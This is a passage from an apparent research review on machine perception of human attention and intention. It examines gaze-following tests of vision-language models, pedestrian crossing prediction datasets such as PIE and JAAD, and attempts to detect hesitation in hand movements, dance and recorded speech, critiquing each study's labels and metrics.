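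The humans judged the earlier photographs of the women, while the models in the table judged the photographs of the man, so the comparison is not exact. Zhang and colleagues consider the two sets about equally hard, and Gaze-LLE's results support this. A version of it scored 64% on a sample of the first set and 65% on natural poses from the second. The gap between humans and GPT-5.2 is far too large to come from a small difference in difficulty. Gaze-LLE and Moondream2 both fell well short of human level here, though they had reached it on GazeFollow.

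### Why the answers follow the head

Suppose a kettle, some tulips and a toy bunny stand in a row, and a man's head points at the kettle while his eyes are on the bunny. A system that uses only the head will answer "kettle" wherever his eyes point. A system that blends the two cues may answer "tulips", because they are in between. A system that can follow the eyes but can't determine which cue the question is about might sometimes answer "kettle" and sometimes "bunny". Zhang and colleagues designed their tests to tell these patterns apart.

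GPT-5.2 was right on 45% of the aligned photographs and 28% of the opposed ones. It gave the same answer for every photograph in 58% of the sets where only the eyes changed, against about 20% expected by chance. For opposed photographs with at least three objects, Zhang and colleagues looked at the cases where GPT-5.2 chose either the object the head faced or the one the eyes were on. When the objects were far apart, it chose the one the head faced in 62% of these cases. Moving the eyes further from the head's direction had at most a slight effect on its answers, so Zhang and colleagues classed it as using the head only. They found that the older GPT-4o did respond to the eyes, but gave the head more weight.

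They then tried to rule out other explanations. Listing the objects from left to right should have helped if the models had trouble matching names to objects, but it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Instructions to find the eyes and trace the line of sight significantly changed only one model's accuracy, by less than a point. Sharper pictures did not help GPT-5.2 either. On a sample of 100 photographs, it scored about 39% at the original resolution, and 34% and 39% at two higher ones. A sample of 100 could easily miss a small improvement, but the humans had managed with the original resolution. Larger or more recent models among the 111 did no better, though all 111 are now old.

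Another possible explanation is that the eyes are too small for the models to pick out. Zhang and colleagues reply that the models also did poorly on aligned photographs, where the direction of the much larger head is enough to find the answer. This is a fair reply, but it weakens their main conclusion about GPT-5.2. A system that followed the head perfectly would be right on every aligned photograph and wrong on every opposed one. GPT-5.2 scored only 45% on aligned photographs and 28% on opposed ones, so it seems to be bad at judging head direction as well as biased towards it. Gaze-LLE fits the paper's title better. The version that Zhang and colleagues later retrained initially scored 63% on aligned photographs and 16%, worse than guessing, on opposed ones.

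Zhang and colleagues think the main cause is training data, since few pictures on the internet show eyes clearly and even fewer show them pointing in a different direction from the head. To test this, they fine-tuned Gaze-LLE on 70% of their own photographs from both sets and kept 20% for the final test. Over five runs, average accuracy rose from about 16% to 34% on opposed photographs, from 65% to 77% on natural poses, and from 63% to 70% on aligned ones.

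So the design of Gaze-LLE does not prevent it from learning to use the eyes, at least a little. But the evidence is weaker than the doubling suggests, because Zhang and colleagues split the photographs at random, so the same man at the same table appears in both training and testing. The retrained system was right on 98% of its training photographs, which suggests that it memorised much of what it learned. The experiment is also weak evidence about chatbots, because Gaze-LLE is a specialised system.

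*Gaze4HRI* (2026) independently supports the data explanation. It tests networks that estimate gaze direction, for use in robots, when people's heads and eyes point in different directions. For one network trained on a collection called Gaze360, each extra degree of difference between head and eyes added 0.99 degrees of error. That is almost exactly what would happen if the network made no use of the eyes and output the direction of the head. The difference affected networks trained on another collection, ETH-X, much less.

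The study by Zhang and colleagues has other limits. The main photographs show one man and the earlier ones two women, so an unusual face could have affected the results. Some of the opposed poses, with the head facing one end of the table and the eyes on the other, are rare in life, and Zhang and colleagues have no figures on how rare. More surprisingly, no human participants judged the opposed photographs, though people would presumably do better than 28%.

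The models also had to answer with a letter straight away, which may have made them less accurate. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, on GazeFollow. Its average distance error was 0.332 when it answered directly and 0.244 when the instructions suggested a step-by-step analysis first. Two worked examples reduced the error to 0.215.

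### What training on gaze changes

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a possible shortage of suitable data by turning GazeFollow into 489,000 questions and answers about 124,000 pictures. Three types of question cover what a person is looking at, in which of eight directions, and at which coordinates. In a fourth type, the description of the person fits several people in the picture or nobody, and the model should say so instead of inventing an answer.

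Training on these questions raised the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy on direction from 33% to 86% and cut its average error in direction from 58 degrees to 9. Its distance error fell from 0.281 to 0.067, and it became almost perfect at recognising ambiguous descriptions. Its error in direction also fell by 60% on video frames from a collection it had not trained on, so it had not just memorised the GazeFollow pictures.

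Its descriptions of the object improved much less, from 0.564 to 0.637 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain may come from learning the style of the model that graded the descriptions, which had also written the reference answers. When Wang, Cui and colleagues trained only on questions about objects, the average error in direction stayed at 39 degrees, so learning to identify what people are looking at apparently does little to improve a model's estimates of gaze direction.

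General-purpose models have improved too. The table gives average distance errors, but each test uses different pictures and instructions, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Test | General-purpose models | Best model trained on gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Cui and colleagues, December 2025 | GPT-5: 0.217; Claude 4 Opus: 0.208; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.143 | Qwen3-VL after training: 0.063 |
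| Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, May 2026 | ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking: 0.164; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.131 | MTGS, a specialised system: 0.096 |
| Tang and colleagues, November 2026 | Grok-4.6: 0.241; GPT-5.6-Sol: 0.176; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.131 | LookAnything: 0.094 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores show how much the set-up matters. In May it scored 0.131 with worked examples and a box around the person's head. In November it scored 0.194 on other pictures, with no examples and the person described only in words. The table is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's models got worse between May and November.

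In every row, a model trained on gaze beats the general-purpose ones, and LookAnything does so with only about 2 billion parameters. The gap depends on the question. In November, GPT-5.6-Sol picked the correct gaze direction from four options 57% of the time, against 86% for LookAnything. On whether someone was making eye contact with the camera wearer, the scores were 82% and 85%. Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in May. ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking came close to the specialised system at telling whether two people were looking at each other, but was much worse at finding exactly where someone was looking. They suggest that language models have learned a lot about social situations, which helps with such questions. It may also help that people who look at each other usually turn their heads to do it.

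None of these three tests isolates cases where the head and eyes point in different directions, so they cannot show whether newer models still have the bias that Zhang and colleagues found. A result from November hints that training can teach a model to use the eyes. When Tang and colleagues kept the image-processing part of LookAnything fixed during training, its average error over five collections rose from 0.109 to 0.138. They take this as a sign that the model has to learn subtle cues such as eye orientation. Running LookAnything and the latest general-purpose models on the opposed photographs, which are public, would test for the bias directly.

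### From looking to noticing

Even a perfect score on those photographs would only show that a machine can tell where the eyes point. The man in them knew which object he was supposed to look at, and nobody recorded what he noticed. He could have looked at the bunny while thinking about something else.

More or sharper photographs would not show whether someone noticed what they were looking at. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla in their lung scans had looked straight at it. A photograph of one of them at that moment could be identical to a photograph of a colleague who looked at the gorilla and noticed it. A system that has only the photograph would have to give the same answer for both, so it would be wrong about one of them. At best it could learn how often people in general notice what they look at, not whether this person did.

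To learn more than where someone is looking, a system needs evidence from outside the picture, such as what the person says or does afterwards. A photograph can show that the person at the kerb is looking at the approaching car, but whether they have noticed it slowing down may only become clear when they step out or stay where they are.

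## Recorded traffic: will this pedestrian cross?

A photograph can show where a person at the kerb is looking, but dashboard camera video also lets researchers check whether that person then stepped into the road. Researchers have used thousands of these recordings to train and test programs that forecast crossings. The recordings show fairly reliably what people did, but researchers asked strangers to label what those people wanted to do.

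### Labels for an invisible intention

PIE, short for Pedestrian Intention Estimation, is one of the two most widely used collections. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues filmed six hours of daytime video from a car in downtown Toronto and published it in 2019 (*PIE*). For each of 1,842 pedestrians, they cut a clip of about three seconds that ended shortly before the person crossed or could have crossed. Viewers watched the clip once, with an arrow marking the pedestrian, and answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in a laboratory watched every clip, and online workers in Canada and the United States supplied ten more answers for each. In total, over 700 people gave 27,630 answers.

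| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers thought the person wanted to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Viewers did not think so | 2 | 430 |

York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, the web page for the collection, gives slightly different counts (519, 894 and 429, with no fourth group). In both sets of counts, most of the people who seemed to want to cross did not cross in front of the car. Many of the 898 may have waited for it to pass.

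By these numbers, intention alone is a poor predictor of what a pedestrian will do in the next few seconds. A program that predicted a crossing whenever viewers thought the person wanted to cross would be correct for 51% of the pedestrians, compared with 72% for one that always predicted "will not cross".

Rasouli and colleagues find it reassuring that viewers judged only two of the people who crossed as not wanting to. Viewers said yes for 77% of all pedestrians, which made it easier to miss few crossers, but if they had said yes equally often at random, they would have missed about 120. Their judgments therefore did carry real information about who would cross. This only checks their judgments of people who crossed, though. Nobody knows how many of the 898 people who were judged to want to cross but didn't actually wanted to.

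Rasouli and colleagues acknowledge that to find out, researchers would have to interview people in the street and watch what they did after the car had gone. They considered this infeasible, so they checked whether viewers agreed with each other. They report agreement of 0.97 for the laboratory group and 0.93 for the online workers, where 1 is perfect. Both figures are for the group's average answers, and averaging reduces the effect of individual differences. The standard conversion gives about 0.87 for a single laboratory viewer and 0.57 for a single online worker. The averages are therefore a dependable record of what viewers think, much more so than one viewer's opinion.

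Viewers can be wrong even when they all agree. If they all thought that somebody waiting for a lift wanted to cross, a program that correctly judged otherwise would lose marks. Viewers had the most trouble with people who stood near the kerb or in the road while busy with a phone or a companion, and with people near a bus stop close to a crossing. They would also have found the person in this report's street scene difficult to judge.

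JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving), the other widely used collection, has 346 clips from North America and Europe. Its intention labels are weaker because annotators marked pedestrians as not intending to cross if they seemed irrelevant or did not interact with the car, and marked all the others as intending to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped create both collections, chose not to use these labels in their 2024 benchmark because of the obvious bias.

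PIE's high share of yeses also means that a program can predict most of the labels by always answering yes. Rasouli and colleagues trained a network that matched the viewers' verdict 79% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's yeses that are right, with recall, the share of the true yes cases it finds, and is low if either is low. If the test clips had the same share of yeses as the whole collection, a program that always answered "wants to cross" would have matched the verdict 77% of the time, also with an F1 of 0.87.

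### From half a second of video to a forecast

Most predictors rely on detection software that draws a box around each pedestrian in every frame, and a tracker that links the boxes so that the predictor can follow one person over time. The box's position and size show roughly where the person is and how they are moving relative to the car. Many predictors also receive the person's pose (as a set of points marking the joints), a picture of the surroundings, and the car's own speed.

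In the usual test, the predictor receives 16 frames, or about half a second of video, and must predict whether the person will start to cross one to two seconds later. The 2024 benchmark extends this range to three seconds. The predictor produces a probability, which usually counts as a forecast of crossing if it is above a threshold.

A recent model, TrajFusionNet+ (Landry and Akhloufi, September 2026), first forecasts the pedestrian's bounding boxes and the car's speed for the next two seconds. It draws the past and forecast boxes onto the video frames to mark the person's path, and one part of the network processes these frames. Another part receives the distances and angles from the pedestrian to the nearest road and pavement, the two largest vehicles and two other pedestrians. A final layer combines the results. These steps take about 0.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, during which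 a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres. Finding and tracking the pedestrian takes additional time.

The network has no separate input for the eyes and no explicit representation of what the pedestrian believes about the car. It may learn some of this from the images, but it is trained only to predict whether the pedestrian will cross.

The test is also easier than real driving in one way, because researchers choose the clips by working back from the moment a person began to cross or, for those who did not cross, from the last moment the camera could see them. On the road, nothing marks these moments in advance, so a car has to make a forecast for every pedestrian many times a second. Most of the time nobody is about to cross, so false alarms would probably be more common on the road than in the test.

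### Intention against action

Rasouli and Kotseruba used PIE to retrain four predictors on both tasks. For intention, they divided the viewers' average answers into three classes: does not want to cross, unsure, and wants to cross. The best predictor was right on 76% of the test samples, but always answering "wants to cross" would have been right on 75%. Each sample is a half-second observation, and most pedestrians appear in several. For action, a predictor called PedFormer reached 89% accuracy, compared with 72% for always answering "will not cross".

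Balanced accuracy gives a fairer comparison. It averages the share of correct answers in each class, so a predictor that always names the most common class scores no better than chance. The best score was 0.45 for intention, where chance is 0.33, and 0.85 for action, where chance is 0.50. These results are about 18% of the way from chance to a perfect score for intention and 70% for action.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. The "unsure" class contains people whose intentions viewers disagreed about or could not decide on, and 78% of its test samples show people who were mostly standing still, so a predictor could hardly do well there by watching movement. The two predictors that relied more on images of the person were the most accurate on intention, while PedFormer, which relies mainly on the movement of the pedestrian and the car, was best at predicting action on nearly every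 measure. Posture and surroundings may be more useful for inferring what someone wants, and movement for predicting what they will do in the next three seconds.

Forecasts for the same pedestrian also changed from one sample to the next. When Rasouli and Kotseruba averaged each pedestrian's samples, PedFormer's accuracy on action was 91%. When they counted a pedestrian as correct only if every sample gave the right answer, it fell to 80%. On intention, PCPA, one of the image-based predictors, fell from 77% to 59%. The stricter measure is bound to give lower scores, and a changed forecast is not always a mistake, because a person who hesitates is briefly less likely to cross. But a car that braked and accelerated with each change would be hard for a pedestrian to read, and could itself make the pedestrian hesitate.

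When Rasouli and Kotseruba gave more weight to the earliest forecasts, made up to three seconds before the event, PedFormer's performance fell surprisingly little, by one percentage point in accuracy and four in precision.

Their third task, event risk assessment, is to predict whether a pedestrian will be in a dangerous place, regardless of whether they want to cross or do cross. They divided the camera's view into 12 vertical strips, treating the centre as the most dangerous, and tested whether models could predict which strip the pedestrian would be in after three seconds. PedFormer chose correctly 80% of the time on PIE. Its score was 65% when errors near the centre counted for more. Predictions were best near the edges, where people often stand still and where predictions are least useful to a car.

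### How the car's speed affects the scores

The most striking result in the benchmark is that performance drops sharply at higher speeds. The table shows PedFormer's average precision for predicting crossings on PIE, grouped by the speed of the camera car.

| Car's speed | Samples followed by a crossing | Share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 792 of 1,002 | 79% | 0.950 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 170 of 359 | 47% | 0.876 |
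| 5–10 km/h | 102 of 364 | 28% | 0.854 |
| 10–20 km/h | 87 of 835 | 10% | 0.725 |
| 20–30 km/h | 79 of 1,206 | 7% | 0.407 |
| Over 30 km/h | 25 of 692 | 4% | 0.163 |

To calculate average precision, researchers sort the samples from the highest predicted chance of crossing to the lowest. For each real crossing, they find what share of the samples up to and including it were crossings, then average these shares. A perfect ordering scores 1. A random ordering scores about the base rate, which is 0.79 when the car is stationary and 0.036 when it is going faster than 30 km/h.

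The paper gives no formula for its "mean average precision", but the scores in the table must cover crossings alone. The name usually means an average over all the classes, which here would be crossing and not crossing. Among the fast samples, 667 of 692 are not crossings, so even the worst possible ordering would score over 0.87 for the "not crossing" class. The average of the two classes would then be above 0.4, but the table reports 0.163.

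PedFormer's score fell by 0.79 between the first row and the last, while the score for random ordering fell by 0.75. One cannot simply subtract the second drop from the first, because a predictor has little room to improve on a base rate of 79%. A better comparison is with the score PedFormer would have had at high speed if it had distinguished crossers from non-crossers as well as it did when the car was stationary. That score is about 0.26, assuming that the values it assigns to the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

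On that assumption, the change in the base rate accounts for about 0.69 of the fall, or nearly 90%. The remaining 0.10 would reflect a real loss of ability, which is plausible because a moving camera makes pedestrians' movements harder to interpret. This remainder is also uncertain because it is based on 25 samples, some of which may show the same person.

The base rate explains most of the low score, but at speeds over 30 km/h the predictor still has to pick out a few people who will cross from hundreds who will stay where they are. If the threshold for a warning is low, nearly all the warnings will be false, and if it is high, the predictor will miss people who cross when the car is moving fast enough for a collision to do most harm.

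Different crossing rates may also fully explain why PedFormer scored lower for standing people than for walking people. Its average precision was 0.82 for standing and 0.93 for walking, and Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that standing people are harder to predict. But only 18% of the standing samples led to a crossing, compared with 51% of the walking ones.

### Predicting from the driver's behaviour

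A program that ignored the pedestrian and simply predicted a crossing whenever the camera car was stationary would correctly predict 792 crossings and 2,993 non-crossings, or 85% of the 4,458 samples in the table. PedFormer got 89% right and PCPA 86%. SFGRU, the other image-based predictor, got 83%, which is worse than this simple rule.

The rule works because a human was driving. The car was often stationary because the driver had stopped at a red light or had seen somebody who wanted to cross. A predictor that receives the car's speed can therefore use what the driver noticed. In a self-driving car, this information would be partly circular, because the speed would depend on the software's earlier predictions. If the software failed to notice a pedestrian and did not slow the car, the unchanged speed would count as evidence that the person would not cross.

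Modern predictors do not depend entirely on this cue. When Landry and Akhloufi removed the car's speed from TrajFusionNet+, its accuracy on PIE fell from 93% to 90% and its F1 from 0.87 to 0.81. But this did not remove the cue completely, because the pictures still show whether the car is moving. A better test would use clips in which the car was travelling at the same speed and measure how well the predictor separates pedestrians who cross from those who don't.

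### New streets

A predictor that has learned patterns specific to one city or camera should do worse elsewhere. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested this with eleven predictors in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*. They trained each one on PIE and tested it on JAAD, and vice versa, leaving out the car's speed because JAAD does not give it in numbers. Every predictor got substantially worse, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to how common crossings were.

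The models' ranking also changed. Two general-purpose video networks did about as well as predictors designed for pedestrians, which suggests that some of the published progress came from fitting the quirks of one dataset.

Gesnouin and colleagues also examined calibration, which is how closely a predictor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated predictor is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Two predictors in the study were almost equally good at ranking crossers above non-crossers on JAAD, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for one and 22 for the other. A car that weighs the drawbacks of stopping against the chance of a crossing would make much worse decisions with the second predictor, though the two would score about the same in most published comparisons.

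Training on both collections together helps but does not remove the problem. Landry and Akhloufi did this in 2026, again without the car's speed. TrajFusionNet+ reached an F1 of 0.77 on PIE, compared with 0.87 when it was trained on PIE alone and given the speed. Removing the speed accounts for 0.06 of that drop, so mixing the collections apparently lowered the score by about 0.04. One older predictor predicted that nearly everyone in JAAD would cross, and its accuracy there was 20%. This test was easier than the one from 2022, because each predictor had trained on clips from both collections it was tested on.

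Streets where drivers seldom give way pose a different problem. For *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues (2025) filmed about 5,000 pedestrians in dense Indian traffic, by day and by night. Many of the streets had no signals or marked crossings. Pedestrians there often adjust their pace and path as they go, and may pause or turn back after starting to cross. Traffic researchers call this rolling behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian hesitates and the car drives on, whereas the driver in a comparable scene from PIE lets the person cross.

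The main measure was AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. Random guessing would score 0.5. PCPA, the best of eight predictors on the Indian streets, scored 0.71 there, compared with 0.86 on PIE. The paper's summary gives this difference as a drop of "up to 15%", but it is 15 points on a 100-point scale. MaskPCPA, a variant that had matched PCPA's AUC on PIE, fell further, by 25 points to 0.61.

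Bokkasam and colleagues divided the Indian recordings into a training part and a test part, so they appear to have retrained the predictors on local streets before testing them. If so, this traffic is harder to predict even for predictors trained on it, and one trained only on the Toronto recordings might do worse still. Darkness was part of the difficulty, since PCPA scored 0.74 by day and 0.65 at night. PIE contains no night driving. The lack of signals was apparently less of a problem than one might expect, as PCPA scored 0.72 at places without them and 0.66 at places with them.

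### Vision-language models on the street

A vision-language model might avoid some of these problems, because it has learned about buses, traffic lights and phones from far more than a few hours of driving. In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) gave GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model, 16 video frames with a red box around the pedestrian. They searched automatically for the instructions that worked best.

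On PIE, GPT-4V was right 81% of the time, well below the 91% of PIP-Net, a specialised predictor. It had the highest accuracy on two smaller collections, but only by about five of the 126 test clips from JAAD (4 percentage points) and about one of the 94 clips from a third collection (1 point). On each, a specialised predictor had a better F1. The paper's claim that vision-language models outperform conventional predictors is therefore too strong, at least for GPT-4V.

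GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. On the clips that Azarmi and colleagues used for tuning, it was right 54% of the time with the simplest type of instruction and 62% when it also had to consider posture and body orientation. Telling it how the car's speed had changed raised this to 72%, so it too gained a lot from information about the driver's behaviour.

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, June 2026) used video from the pedestrian's own point of view, as smart glasses might record it. The recordings came from people walking among automated shuttles in virtual reality. After two seconds of video, the model had to predict whether the pedestrian would cross or give way in the next second. Always answering "give way" would have been right 57% of the time.

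Without any training on the task, the models were right 57% to 63% of the time. They were fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Instructions to reason step by step did not help. In one example, a model described the scene correctly but treated a shuttle that had stopped for the wearer as moving, so it misjudged whether crossing was safe.

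Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 78% for one model and 79% for another, compared with 73% for a smaller network that Li and colleagues trained from scratch on image features. The people in the test had not appeared in the training clips, so the models had not just memorised individuals. Adding the wearer's gaze and movement improved the first model further. Li and colleagues describe this result as 14.5% better than the smaller network's. That seems to be a relative figure, which would mean an accuracy of about 83%.

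Li and colleagues labelled a clip "cross" if the wearer walked faster than a set speed for most of the next second. Someone already walking at that speed will probably keep going, so giving the model the wearer's current speed reveals part of the answer. The gain from movement therefore needs careful interpretation. The extra gain from gaze is more interesting, because the label's definition does not include gaze. It suggests that where people look contains information about their next step that their movement does not.

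### Current scores

By the usual measures, predictors have nearly stopped improving on PIE. The table shows some of the results Landry and Akhloufi collected for predictors trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Predictor | Year | Accuracy on PIE | F1 on PIE | Accuracy on JAAD | F1 on JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF-GRU | 2020 | 82% | 0.69 | 84% | 0.65 |
| PCPA | 2020 | 86% | 0.78 | 83% | 0.57 |
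| PedFormer | 2023 | 93% | 0.87 | 93% | 0.54 |
| TrajFusionNet+ | 2026 | 93% | 0.87 | 89% | 0.73 |

PedFormer is more accurate than TrajFusionNet+ on JAAD, but it misses 54% of the people who cross. It is still right 93% of the time because crossers are a small minority in that dataset. TrajFusionNet+ misses 18% of crossers but raises more false alarms, and about 35% of its crossing forecasts are wrong. On PIE, it misses 12% of crossers, and 14% of its crossing forecasts are wrong.

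Each of these errors is in a single forecast made from half a second of video. They do not translate into a rate of collisions, because a real car would get many chances to correct itself and could slow down without being sure. For the same reason, a better score on PIE would not by itself show that a car had become safer. The section on deployed systems covers crashes and near misses.

*TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) gives examples of errors made by the previous version of its predictor. In one, the car was turning, which made a person walking along the roadside appear to move across the camera's view, and the predictor wrongly forecast a crossing. In another, someone stood almost still near a zebra crossing but not in front of it, and the predictor forecast that they would not cross. When the car stopped to let other people use the crossing, this person quickly took the chance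 to cross beside it. Observing them for longer before the car stopped might not have helped, because they may not have had an opportunity to cross until then.

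## Recordings of movement and speech: can a machine recognise hesitation?

A pedestrian who stands still near a crossing may be undecided or may be waiting for the traffic to stop. Dashboard cameras film pedestrians from a distance. With close-up recordings of hands and voices, researchers can time a pause to a fraction of a second, but they still have to find out which pauses came from indecision.

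### How a slow hand becomes a score

In the September 2026 assembly study, *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, ten people with an average age of about 22 built a simplified gearbox while a robot arm handed them parts. A camera that records depth as well as colour tracked their hands. The software calculates hesitation in four steps:

1. It smooths the recorded hand positions, then divides the distance between consecutive positions by the time between them to get the hand's speed.
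2. It checks whether the person and the robot are in a period of collaboration, and whether their current operation is still unfinished.
3. If both are true and the hand is slower than a set threshold, it counts that moment as hesitation.
4. It adds up these moments and divides the total by the valid collaboration time so far.

If the collaboration has lasted 40 seconds and the hand was slow for 10 of them, the score is 0.25. If the robot takes 6 seconds longer to bring the part and the worker holds still until it arrives, the score rises to 16/46, or 0.35, although the worker was never unsure. The paper gives waiting for assistance as an example of what the measure should capture. That may be reasonable for its purpose, which is to estimate how demanding the robot is to work with, but it makes the score a poor measure of indecision. The paper also suggests that a robot could respond to more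 hesitation with slower handovers, which could create a loop because the worker would wait longer and the score would rise again.

There is little evidence that the score tracks anything in the worker's mind. Participants wore sensors, and the paper shows one interaction, chosen as representative, in which skin conductance and muscle activity changed during two detected pauses. Skin conductance rises with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. But both signals also varied outside the pauses, and muscle activity is likely to change whenever a hand stops, whatever the reason.

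Heart measurements were significantly associated with the system's overall workload score in seven of nine participants. But hesitation is only one of five components of that score, and the paper does not give the direction or strength of the associations. It also includes no reports from participants or labels from observers of when the participants were unsure, so readers cannot tell how many of the detected hesitations were real.

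### Two hands reaching for one object

The roboticist AJung Moon and colleagues used observers' judgements as the standard for hesitation in *Did you see it hesitate?* (Moon, Parker et al., 2011). They recorded people reaching for something and pulling back, some of them hesitantly, and replayed the movements on a robot arm. They asked 86 people to watch the human and robot versions and score whether they saw hesitation. The respondents could recognise it even in the robot arm's movements.

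Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, extracted from recordings like these a characteristic pattern in how the hand speeds up and slows down. She used it to design a motion for robots that reach for an object at the same moment as a person. People perceived the motion as hesitant, both when they watched it and when they worked beside the robot. Compared with the abrupt stop that industrial robots typically use to avoid a collision, the hesitant motion did not significantly help or harm the team's performance or people's opinion of the robot.

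These results suggest that how a hand slows down carries information that a simple speed threshold does not capture. The rule in the assembly study would count a hesitant retreat and an abrupt stop the same once the hand was slow enough. A detector based on acceleration might do better, but Moon tested whether people recognise hesitation in a robot, not whether a program can recognise it in people.

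Moon's recordings also don't show that the person was undecided, since people sometimes hesitate to let someone else go first. Her later research treats hesitation as a form of negotiation. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) describes robot movements that let a person and a robot settle who goes first. These movements led to better results than merely stopping the robot. In experiments for Moon's 2017 thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, such negotiation resolved conflicts faster and improved the outcome of the shared task.

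### Hesitation performed on request

In *Dance2Hesitate*, published in March 2026, researchers asked 14 dancers to reach for a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. This produced 84 recordings of arm movements. The dancers also performed extreme hesitancy with the whole body, in 70 recordings meant to capture posture and shifts of weight. Eleven of them guided a robot arm towards the tower by hand, which added another 66 recordings.

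The start and the target stayed the same throughout, so differences between the recordings should come mainly from how the dancers expressed hesitancy. The paper suggests that pauses and delayed commitment may be universal signs of hesitancy, while other features may be embellishments that dancers add. It proposes comparing dancers with actors and puppeteers to test this. This is still a hypothesis, because the paper doesn't analyse what the recordings have in common or test how well a program can recognise the three levels.

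The labels are unusually clear because each dancer knew which level of hesitation to perform. But the dancers were acting out hesitation for robots to display, and had no reason to be undecided about touching the blocks. The researchers chose dancers partly because trained performers vary less and make the levels easier to tell apart. A program could therefore learn to grade these performances very well and still miss the smaller, messier pauses of someone who is really unsure.

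*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem in research on robots that display uncertainty. Most methods use a single probability or hesitation gesture to represent uncertainty, and they seldom distinguish between curiosity, fear, disengagement, and a conflict between approaching and withdrawing. A person in any of these states might stop with a hand in mid-air.

### Mixed feelings on camera

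Recordings of speech come closer to real indecision. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of videos meant to help online health programmes detect when someone has doubts about changing a habit, as a therapist might. The researchers recruited 300 adults across Canada, who filmed themselves at home while an on-screen avatar took them through seven prompts. One prompt asked what they usually do after waking up. Others asked about something they enjoy but wish they would stop doing, or something they have been putting off. The 1,427 videos average 27 seconds in length.

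Three trained experts in behavioural science divided the videos between them, so each video has one expert's labels. They used the person's face, body, voice and words to mark whether ambivalence or hesitancy was present and when it began and ended. They found it in 55% of the videos but only 17% of the running time, in episodes of about four seconds. Pauses were the most common cue in the voice. The experts were supposed to count a pause only if it differed from the speaker's usual pace, and they could watch the person's other videos when a case was unclear.

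The label combines two states because they look alike in practice. Hesitancy means not having fully made up one's mind, while ambivalence means having both positive and negative feelings about the same thing. Someone who has firmly decided to stop smoking but misses it is ambivalent but not undecided, and would still get the label. Participants could rate their own emotional response after each question, but González-González and colleagues did not use these ratings as labels. The BAH labels record what observers thought, as the intention labels for pedestrians do.

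González-González and colleagues measured the experts' agreement by having all three label a sample of about ten videos. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.65 on whether a video contained ambivalence or hesitancy. With yes and no about equally common, this corresponds to two experts agreeing on roughly 83% of videos. They scored only 0.41 on which frames contained it. Ten videos are too few for a precise estimate, but the experts evidently found it harder to tell when somebody hesitated than whether they did.

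### What the programs recognise

Several teams have since competed to predict these labels. The final test of the 2026 competition used 152 videos from 30 people who did not appear in the earlier data, according to *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (2026). The score is the average of two F1 values, one for the videos with ambivalence or hesitancy and one for the rest. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 13 teams. The best scored 0.796, the next 0.782, and Martins and colleagues came third with 0.746.

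The official baseline of 0.345 makes the winners look better than they are, because tossing a coin would score about 0.50. A program that gave the same answer for every video and was right about 80 of the 152 would score exactly 0.345. The winning score is still well above chance and not far below the rate at which two experts would agree. If that rate is right, a much higher score might mean only that a program had learned the habits of particular labellers.

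Results can also change a lot with new speakers. The system in *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026) scored 0.731 on the public test videos but 0.562 on the final test. *CF-Net* (2026) mentions a team in the previous competition that fell from 0.830 on the videos used for tuning to 0.714 on the hidden test. With only 30 people in the final test, differences of a few points between teams could easily be luck.

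It is less clear that the programs recognise hesitation from pauses. Martins and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping five-second windows and separated speech from silence by loudness. A silence of at least 0.15 seconds counts as a pause, and one of more than 0.5 seconds as a long pause. The software then calculates how often the speaker pauses, the average length of the pauses, and the share of time taken up by long ones. It also measures how fast the person speaks and whether the pitch rises at the end, which can be a sign of doubt.

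Adding only these voice measurements to the system lowered its score on the public test from 0.705 to 0.636. The system's general description of the audio already covered timing and pitch, so this doesn't prove that pauses are useless, but the explicit measurements evidently did not help by themselves. Similarly, a version of the HSEmotion team's system that used only the transcript scored 0.734, about the same as the full system with face and voice.

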